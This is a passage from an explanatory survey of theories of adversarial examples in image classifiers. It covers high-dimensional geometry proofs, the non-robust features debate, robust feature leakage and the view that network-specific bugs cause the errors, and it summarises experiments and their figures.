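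The arithmetic is also incomplete, because a shift of 10.5 changes the classification only if the image's score is within about 10.5 of the boundary between classes. The score is a sum over 150,528 numbers too, so it can be much further away. Suppose a model, again with weights of 0.01, separates plain dark-grey images (every number 0.3) from plain light-grey ones (every number 0.7). The scores are about 452 and 1,054, so each class is about 301 from the halfway point, and a shift of 10.5 changes neither classification.

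*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) also describes classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples. It argues that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data, and that fitting the training images too tightly can tilt the boundary into that position. The linear explanation also doesn't account for why attacks that take many small steps work better than those that take one long step, as Kurakin and colleagues found with Inception v3. High dimension makes a large shift in the model's output possible, but whether the shift is large enough to change the classification depends on what the model has learned.

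### Proofs that errors must lie nearby

Other researchers dropped the assumption of linearity and asked whether any classifier could keep its errors away from most images. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task with no ambiguity. Every point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions, and the classifier has to tell which. A small network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

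They proved that this closeness does not depend on the network. For any classifier that is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. An error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. So making the classifier ten thousand times more accurate only doubles the distance.

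The reason is that nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, wherever one puts the poles. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a typical point is only about 0.045 above or below the equator. The best way to keep errors away from all other points is to gather them in a cap around one pole, but a cap that holds 1% of the surface extends down to about 0.10 above the equator, which is close to most of the sphere.

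The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit, so their errors were about as far from most points as they could be. On this task, making errors is enough for a model to have them near most points. But a network whose structure suited the problem, trained on unlimited data, learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples.

For real images, geometry allows errors to be much further away than they are in a trained network. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network, which had an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors lay at an average distance of 1.3, about a fifth of that.

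Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to the cube of all possible images, with every number between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

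Here U is the highest density the class reaches, compared with images spread evenly over the cube. If U is 1, the class is pure static, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of its images. That length is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 388 at ImageNet size.

For photographs, however, U is enormous. The paper illustrates its perturbations with ε = 10, and at that size the formula gives no guarantee once U exceeds about 10²⁷⁵. If just 1,000 of the 150,528 numbers in an image stay in the same half of their range for every image in a class, U is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Real photographs are far more constrained than that, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The guarantee on the cube is also particularly weak for L∞ budgets, which the linear argument uses.

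Shafahi and colleagues then showed that the number of dimensions is not the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling a digit's width and height quadruples its number of pixels, and they proved that the L2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier exactly doubles. The L2 length of the image also doubles, so enlarging the digits does not make the task more vulnerable in principle. In practice, normally trained classifiers became easier to fool on the larger digits, which the researchers attributed to the training. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 dimensions, were much easier to fool than classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions. The researchers concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their size, and called the question in their title "ill-posed".

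*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a more realistic model of the data. It assumes that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve into a picture. It also assumes that the generator is smooth, meaning that a change of length t to the list changes the picture by at most L·t, for some fixed L. Under these assumptions, more than 80% of images lie within a distance of 2L of an image with a different label, for any classifier that gives no single label to more than half of the images. A typical image has a length of about √d on the same scale, so the change needed to reach a different label is relatively small when d is large and L is small. But with d = 100 and L = 1, the change is a fifth of the length of the image, which is large enough to see.

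On CIFAR-10, the theorem's limit on robustness is that perturbations of at most 10% of an image's length can change the label of a quarter of the images. Perturbations of about 0.02% were enough to fool two ordinary networks, and 0.2% was enough to fool an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore allows classifiers 50 times more robust than the best one tested, and it can't explain why real networks are so far below the limit.

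People withstand perturbations that defeat networks, which is a problem for any claim that all classifiers must fail. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) looked for an explanation in the data. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny part of the space of possible images, a part that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They also proved that a robust classifier does exist if the classes are concentrated in regions with enough space between them, though the proof gives no general way to find it. The impossibility proofs hold for data that are spread out, and photographs apparently are not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial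 examples by itself.

### Untrained convolutional networks

In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel published a theorem about networks closer to those that researchers attack in practice, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers convolutional networks with random weights that answer yes or no according to the sign of a score. For any given image, a single gradient step flips the answer with a probability of at least 0.95. Unless much of the image is close to zero, the ratio of the step's length to the image's length is on the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. At ImageNet size that is 1/388, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network. In general, a perturbation of a smaller order would not be enough.

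The proof shows that, with high probability, the score is within some constant a of zero, the gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that distance along the gradient therefore changes the score by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. Because the gradient hardly changes, the network is almost linear over that distance, which is a provable version of what Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed.

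However, the theorem requires a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen much from one to the next, and smooth activation functions (the nonlinear step after each layer). That excludes ReLU, the standard choice in networks such as ResNet-50. The more serious restriction is that the weights are random. An untrained network's answers are meaningless, so an attack has no correct answer to change. The theorem shows that these networks are already this sensitive before they learn anything. Training would have to remove that sensitivity, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it can.

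### Perceptual manifolds

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also attribute adversarial examples to high dimension, but to the high dimension of the networks' own categories. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class such as "cat" as the set of all images that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random static, change the image step by step along the gradient to raise the confidence in "cat", and stop once it passes 90%. They collected up to a million images for a class and measured how many directions the images vary in.

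Their main measure is the participation ratio. It uses the variance of the images along each of D perpendicular directions, λ₁ to λ_D (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix):

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is k. If they have a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

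The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that there are exponentially many images that a network confidently classifies as cats but people do not. They call this "exponential misalignment" and see it as a warning for AI alignment in general.

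A set that extends in almost every direction in the space of images is close to almost every image. Salvatore and colleagues showed this for randomly placed ellipsoids. The average squared distance from a random image to an ellipsoid of d dimensions includes the term (D − d)/6, where D is the number of dimensions of the whole space. This term is 510 when d is 10 and only 2 when d is 3,060. The total also includes a term for the ellipsoid's size, and in their simulations it fell from about 500 to about 50 as d increased. But a squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a length of at most 1.7. The toy model gets the direction of the effect right, but its perturbations are larger than real ones.

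They also tested the picture-and-text model CLIP, using the prompt "a photo of a bedroom". They accepted only images that CLIP scored as far more similar to the prompt than real photographs usually are (0.6, against about 0.3 for a simple prompt). The participation ratio was above 135,000, and it was the same for a prompt of random letters, so the variety of real bedrooms can't explain the high figure. This control also suggests that the figure has little to do with what CLIP has learned about bedrooms, and mostly reflects how easily a search can push CLIP's output towards any target.

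The main evidence is a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds that were lower in dimension and lay further from a random image. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the manifolds for horse, dog and deer had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and images sampled from them were recognisable as those animals. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and all the samples looked like noise. The same trend appeared on ImageNet.

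### Is the dimension a cause?

None of the 18 networks had been trained to have low-dimensional manifolds, so the predicted correlation could have failed to appear. But the correlation doesn't establish that low dimension makes a network robust. Adversarial training might make a network robust in some other way and lower the dimension of its manifolds as a side effect. To find out, researchers would have to lower the dimension without adversarial training and then attack the network, which Salvatore and colleagues did not do.

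How the manifolds were sampled is a further reason for caution. The search starts from random static, and if a network is easily fooled, the search stops almost at once and the images are still nearly static. Static itself has a very high participation ratio. For N random images that vary equally in all D directions, the formula gives about D/(1 + D/N). For a million CIFAR-sized images, that is 3,063, almost exactly the ordinary network's 3,060.

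With a robust network, the search has to change the images more, and because the changes all have to make the image more like a cat, the results end up with something in common, which lowers the ratio. Measured this way, the dimension partly reflects how much an image must change to alter the network's output, and so does robust accuracy. The two would therefore be somewhat correlated even if the dimension had no causal effect. If the search started from photographs, the ordinary network would presumably score near 10, since the photographs would hardly change. Salvatore and colleagues ran searches from photographs, but to compare distances.

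*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2026 paper, found a correlation in the opposite direction. The researchers took random flat slices through the space of CIFAR-10 images and looked for the slice with the fewest dimensions in which a search could reach 50% confidence in a class. If a slice of d dimensions was enough, they put the dimension of the class region at 3,072 − d. By this measure, more accurate networks had higher-dimensional regions, and so did networks that handled random noise and other corruptions better, including the 15 types in a standard test. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which learn nothing useful, had lower-dimensional regions. The study did not measure robustness to attack, so it doesn't directly contradict the later result. But it means that a low dimension is not a sign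 of a good classifier in general, and that the result depends on how one measures dimension.

Photographs are also a doubtful stand-in for everything people would accept as a cat. People still see a cat when any faint noise is added to a photograph, so the set of images they accept extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions and, strictly speaking, has the same dimension as the network's set. Such a slight spread has little effect on the participation ratio, though. If the numbers in a class of photographs typically vary by a quarter of the brightness range, adding random noise of 8 levels raises the ratio only from 10 to about 10.3.

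So faint noise alone doesn't invalidate the comparison. The larger problem is that people also recognise cats in line drawings, cartoons and the repainted pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, and nobody has sampled the full set of images that people recognise as cats. Salvatore and colleagues compared images that a search made from static with photographs, and that difference must account for part of the gap between 3,060 and 10. Their evidence more strongly supports the simpler claim that ordinary networks assign over 90% confidence to a vast number of images in which people see only static.

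### Why different models make the same errors

Transfer is the hardest observation to explain with the geometric view. High dimension may explain why most images lie close to an error, but the errors of separately trained models could lie in quite different directions. In the worked example above, a perturbation aligned with one classifier's weights moves its score by 10.5. If a second classifier's weights have unrelated signs, the same perturbation typically moves its score by 0.03, no more than random noise would. Transfer therefore requires the weights of different models to resemble each other.

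Goodfellow and colleagues recognised this, and suggested that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier for the same task, which changes little with the sample of images it learns from. To test the idea, they made adversarial digits to fool a maxout network and showed them to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the linear classifier also misread a digit, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network misread one, it chose the same wrong label 54.3% of the time. Guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits would give 11%. Across all the digits that fooled the maxout network, including those the other model read correctly, the linear classifier chose the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis explains only some of the shared errors.

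Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved a kind of transfer for their smooth generators. If two classifiers disagree on no more than a share δ of the images, the guaranteed share of images with a small perturbation that changes both answers is only 2δ lower than the guarantee for changing a single answer. But the two classifiers may switch to different wrong labels, and an attack on one of them need not find the perturbation they share. The proof doesn't explain the agreement on particular wrong digits that Goodfellow and colleagues measured. If models agree because training gives them similar weights, the cause probably lies in the training data. The main rival explanation is that the models learn the same predictive patterns from the images.

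## Explanation two: models use predictive patterns that people cannot see

A perturbation may change a network's answer by changing a pattern in the image that helps predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain many such patterns that people don't notice, and that a network trained for accuracy learns them along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then replace one class's faint pattern with another's without changing the ears or tail. If this is right, the network has learned a rule that works well on ordinary photographs, and other networks trained on similar photographs should learn much the same rule and make the same mistakes.

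### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into one number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all the images. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

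E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst perturbation δ in the set Δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class.

Suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After rescaling, both have a usefulness of 0.71. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can reduce the first number's usefulness to 0.57 and the second's to −0.71, so the second is a non-robust feature. If the two numbers vary independently within each class and follow bell curves, the best classifier using only the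 first is right 84% of the time, and the best using both is right 92% of the time. Under attack, accuracy falls to 79% for the classifier that uses only the first number and to about 50% for the one that uses both.

Training for accuracy alone leads to the second classifier. In the simplest version that Ilyas and colleagues give, the loss is

−E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))],

where w_f is the weight on feature f, the sum runs over all features, and b is a constant. A feature affects this loss only through its average agreement with the label, which is its usefulness. The set Δ does not appear, so fragility counts for nothing. Adversarial training does take it into account, because it computes the loss after the worst perturbation. For classes that follow bell curves in many dimensions, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training treats fragile features as if they were noisier than they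 are, and so relies on them less.

### Training on images rebuilt from robust features

Nobody can list the features in a collection of photographs and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a filter. They took the activations in its last layer before the output, g(x), as the features it uses. For every CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered it in 1,000 gradient steps to bring its features close to those of x:

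minimise over x′: ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂.

They gave the result, x′, the label of x. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so only the robust network's features should help to predict the label, and not anything left over from the starting image. They then trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way, without perturbations, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using a standard ResNet-50 in place of the robust network.

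| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

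Ordinary training therefore gave a robust accuracy of 4% or 48% at the smaller budget, depending only on the training images. The result was similar when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images cannot simply have encoded the filter's weights. These results count against any theory in which ordinary training, or a particular network design, always produces fragile classifiers.

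But the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one, especially at the larger budget. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of about 19% at an L2 budget of 0.5 and about 12% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The first figure fell to about 8% when they left out the usual random flipping and cropping of training images. The choice of training images affects robustness, but removing non-robust features from them, at least by this method, leaves most of the problem unsolved.

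### Training on images that look mislabelled

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to keep the non-robust features and make all the others useless. They took a training image, such as a cat, and chose a target class, such as deer. They perturbed the image using PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 so that a standard ResNet-50 would label it "deer". They saved the picture, which still looked like a cat, with the label "deer". After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on these relabeled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

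The researchers made two versions of the training set. In one, the target classes were random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so the target for every cat was deer and the target for every dog was frog. They also used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine-class ImageNet |
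|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed permutation | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would be right 10% of the time. With the fixed permutation, every training picture labelled "deer" showed a cat, yet the network often recognised real deer. It was equally accurate (44%) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected separately.

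If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned those quirks, and they would not have helped it with ordinary photographs. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) reports Eric Wallace's alternative description, in which the first network learns from correct labels and the perturbations pass some of its knowledge to the second. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own claim. They argue that networks with different architectures can't copy each other's weights, so what passes between them must be features, and those features must be good ones if they work on new photographs.

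### Leakage of robust features

The result with random targets has a weakness, because an attack may also add a small amount of a robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attack that can change it by up to 0.1. Before the attack, the feature is uncorrelated with the randomly assigned labels. The attack always pushes it towards the assigned label, which gives it a correlation of 0.1 with that label. A network could learn from this correlation and go on to classify ordinary cats correctly without using non-robust features.

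The fixed permutation prevents this. If every cat has the label "dog", the attack can only lower the feature from 1 to 0.9, so the feature still strongly indicates "cat". A network that relied on it would learn that cat-like pictures are dogs and misclassify ordinary cats.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the size of the leak. He took ten features from a robust linear model, whose robustness he could calculate exactly, and trained a linear classifier on only these features. The classifier got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right with random targets and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, with the fixed permutation. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the CIFAR-10 figure in the original paper is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a more complex model might find more leaked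 features. He concludes that the random-target result needs caution and that the permutation result is on "stronger footing".

The network trained on the permuted CIFAR-10 images got 43.7% of test images right by the true labels and 16.2% by the shifted ones, so it mostly ignored the visible animals. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network instead, the new network scored 5.8% by the true labels and 65.5% by the shifted ones. Those perturbations contained few patterns that were both fragile and predictive, so the new network learned to match the visible animals to the wrong labels.

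The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained their own ResNet-50 on permuted CIFAR-10 images and got a test accuracy of only 21.9%, about half the original figure. A different network reached 38.3% on small pictures from the nine ImageNet classes, compared with about 11% for guessing.

### How the view explains transfer

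The geometric explanation gave no reason for separately trained networks to share their errors, but non-robust features do. If the perturbed cat image contains a pattern that also appears in real photographs of deer, any network that has learned this pattern from real deer will tend to classify the image as a deer. This would explain why Goodfellow and colleagues found that different models often misclassify an altered digit as the same wrong digit.

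Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on five network architectures. They trained each on the permuted images they had made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also trained each in the usual way and measured how often adversarial examples made against the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that learned most from the permuted images were also the easiest to fool. Five architectures is a small sample, and some may simply resemble ResNet-50 more than others. But the trend also fits a result from Preetum Nakkiran, who designed perturbations not to transfer between networks and found that new networks learned almost nothing from them.

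Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks computed on a standard network were largely ineffective against other architectures, even with an L2 budget of 2, but worked far better when computed on a network that had received a little adversarial training. This complicates the account, because if networks shared most of their non-robust features, attacks computed on a standard network should have transferred well. Springer and colleagues suggest that many different small patterns can predict "dog" and that each network learns its own selection of them, while nearly all networks learn the larger patterns. Shared features may well explain why attacks transfer, but networks seem to share the most fragile features least.

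### What counts as a non-robust feature

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in the task of telling frogs from trucks in CIFAR-10. He restricted himself to linear features, for which the robust usefulness is the ordinary usefulness minus a penalty for fragility. In L2 terms, for a feature with weights a, this is

E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖₂ / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over all images. A sum that varies little between images is therefore easy to overturn. When Goh broke the images down into their main directions of variation, he found that fine-grained patterns were fragile but not very useful. None stood out as both fragile and useful.

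He could build such features in two ways. One was to add up many fragile patterns that each barely predicted the label. If the patterns are independent enough, their sum predicts the label well but is still fragile. This makes the explanation similar to that of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny contributions add up.

The other was to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. In the two-number example above, suppose the second number is noise that averages 0 in both classes, and define a feature as the first number plus ten times the second. The feature's usefulness is 0.58, which comes entirely from the first number. But changing the second number by 0.2 moves the feature by 2, enough to reverse its average sign. The feature therefore fits the definition of a non-robust feature, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Goh regards this as a flaw in the definition.

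Engstrom and colleagues accept the point about the definition but say their experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation. If the features were mixtures, an attack on the permuted images would flip only the noise and leave the robust part attached to the wrong label. A network trained on those images would then fail on ordinary photographs, and theirs did not. This argument is convincing, and Goh himself notes that the experiment can distinguish the two constructions, but the field still lacks a definition that distinguishes them.

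Springer and colleagues suspected that many of the fragile patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. To test this, they took a network trained on the permuted images and showed it test images rebuilt from the features of an adversarially trained network. If its fragile patterns had nothing to do with the robust ones, it should have scored no better than chance. It scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, only just above chance, but 22% to 24% on the nine ImageNet classes, about twice chance. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) goes further, explaining the relabelled images by proposing that networks learn from recognisable patterns inside the perturbations. If so, a non-robust feature may be a familiar shape too faint to see in any one picture.

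This explanation doesn't require every adversarial example to work through useful features. Engstrom and colleagues say that some may come from plain faults in a model, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats those as a separate kind that the explanation doesn't cover.

### Models trained without labels

Li and colleagues doubt that a feature is truly useful if only one kind of training can use it. They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's features and measured the classifier's accuracy relative to what the same method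 achieves with ordinary images.

Li and colleagues used images rebuilt with a robust or a standard network, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, rather than the relabelled images from the second. On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative score among the four methods was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. The non-robust images worked well only for training on labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

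However, the low score has a simpler explanation. The non-robust images stay within an L2 distance of 0.5 of their random starting pictures, so an image labeled "deer" may plainly show a truck. A method that doesn't use labels will mostly learn about the truck. In the robust images, the visible content matches the label. The comparison therefore shows that the non-robust patterns are faint next to the rest of the picture, not that they fail to predict the label.

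Their results on transfer are harder to dismiss. Adversarial examples transferred easily between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained on labels and one trained by contrastive learning. If every successful network had to learn the same fragile patterns, the examples should have fooled both ResNet-50s. The photographs seem to contain many predictive patterns, and the training method seems to affect which ones a network uses. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for this when they denied that adversarial examples result purely from the dataset.

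### Medical images, within and outside the training distribution

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound scans. They perturbed each training image towards a random wrong diagnosis or tissue type, within an L∞ budget of 4/255, and trained a new network on the relabelled images. Its accuracy, averaged equally across classes, was 59.24% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random and there was no permuted version, leaked robust features may account for part of this accuracy.

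They also compared ordinary and adversarial training on the original images, and tested both on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast or heavy compression.

| Images | Training | Accuracy, ordinary test images | Accuracy, corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
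| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Mouton and colleagues attribute the differences to non-robust features, which raise accuracy on images like the training set and lower it on images that differ. Adversarial training gave the better result on corrupted images in four of the five collections, all but pneumonia. Networks trained only on the relabelled images mostly fell to just above chance on the corrupted ones.

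The attribution is plausible, but blur, noise and compression are the kinds of change that would erase a faint pattern. Images from another hospital or scanner would be a fairer test of whether the patterns remain predictive in practice, and Mouton and colleagues list the lack of such images among the limits of their study. They also did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. With ordinary photographs, robust features do not always help on unfamiliar images, since adversarial training slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A.

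### Irrelevant to whom?

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a perturbation is relevant to the task the network was trained on, which was to predict labels for pictures from a certain source. For that task, a faint texture that goes with deer is as good a clue as antlers. People often call the perturbation irrelevant because they can't see it and would not accept it as a reason to call a cat a deer. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", since people decide which changes to an image should not matter. They add that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of its answers can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

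But a pattern can predict the label without being a property of the object in the picture. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that researchers have treated non-robust features as either noise or real properties of objects, and have overlooked artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by the way an instrument processes its input. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is, but its shape depends on the lens. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura when he cycled through it. During his time there he had the aura nowhere else, so it predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of the forest.

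He claims only that non-robust features might be artefacts. A feature that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see real differences in plumage that people miss. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. The lens flares in a *Star Trek* film were part of the picture rather than artefacts, because the director wanted them there.

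The relabelling experiment limits what kind of artefact these features could be. Even if the pattern arises inside the network, something in the photograph has to trigger it, and has to do so more often for one class than for another. Otherwise the second network could not have classified ordinary photographs. The experiment doesn't show whether the trigger comes from the deer, the places where people photograph deer, or the cameras and file formats people use.

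Buckner proposes to look for artefacts by comparing different methods, because a pattern that many dissimilar methods find is less likely to be a product of any one of them. The transfer results of Li and colleagues are in effect such a comparison, and they support the artefact view, since the fragile patterns seem to depend on training with labels. But this evidence is weak, because a method that never uses labels is unlikely to pick up a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. The results of Springer and colleagues on the nine ImageNet classes are evidence against the artefact view, because they link some fragile patterns to larger ones that people recognise.

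His other test is intervention. Medicine that stopped the aura would change nothing in the forest. To apply this test to photographs, someone would have to photograph the same animals with different cameras and in different places, and check whether the pattern stayed with the animal. Editing pixels would not be enough, because erasing a deer's antlers from a picture does nothing to the deer. Ilyas and colleagues worked with existing photographs, so their experiments cannot show whether the patterns stay with the animals. The answer makes no difference to accuracy on more pictures from the same source, but it matters when the camera or scanner changes, because a pattern that came from the old equipment would then stop predicting the label.

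## Explanation three: the fault lies in the trained network

A network could be fragile even if its training images contained no faint predictive patterns. It might have fitted those images too closely, or training might favour a fragile solution even when a sturdier one exists. The way a network stores what it has learned could also make it easy to fool. Researchers often call such faults bugs, in contrast to the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call features.

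### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that exploit one network's private errors. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and blue is then a genuine clue to "plane". To keep such clues out, he trained ten siblings of the network he was attacking. They were ResNet18s trained on the same CIFAR-10 task from different random starting parameters. He then searched for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

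loss(f, x′, target label) + average of loss(fᵢ, x′, true label),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are its siblings. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the siblings on the right one. Anything in the image that really suggested a plane would sway the siblings too, so the search avoids it.

He tried the results on a newly trained ResNet18 that had played no part in the search.

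| Attack | Budget | Success on the network attacked | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | L∞, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's method | L∞, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Standard PGD | L2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's method | L2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The attack worked almost as well when it had to avoid everything the sibling networks respond to, so most pictures must have perturbations nearby that fool one network and no other.

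Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment, in which a new network trains on perturbed pictures labelled as the next class. The new network got 23.7% of ordinary test images right when the perturbations came from standard PGD under the L∞ budget. With his perturbations it got only 2.5% right, below the 10% expected from guessing, and it gave 75.9% of the images the shifted label. It had learned to match the visible object to the shifted label, calling cats deer, for example, and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

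Nakkiran's figures for standard PGD are weaker than the original ones. The network that scored 23.7% gave the shifted label to 40.4% of the images, so it relied more on the visible animals than on the perturbations. In the original experiment, the network relied more on the perturbations. Nakkiran used a smaller network and different budgets, which may explain the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing a model's bugs will not get rid of adversarial examples as long as the model also relies on fragile patterns that predict the label. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also count Nakkiran's result as support, because the perturbations fell on the trend line of their earlier plot of transfer against learnability.

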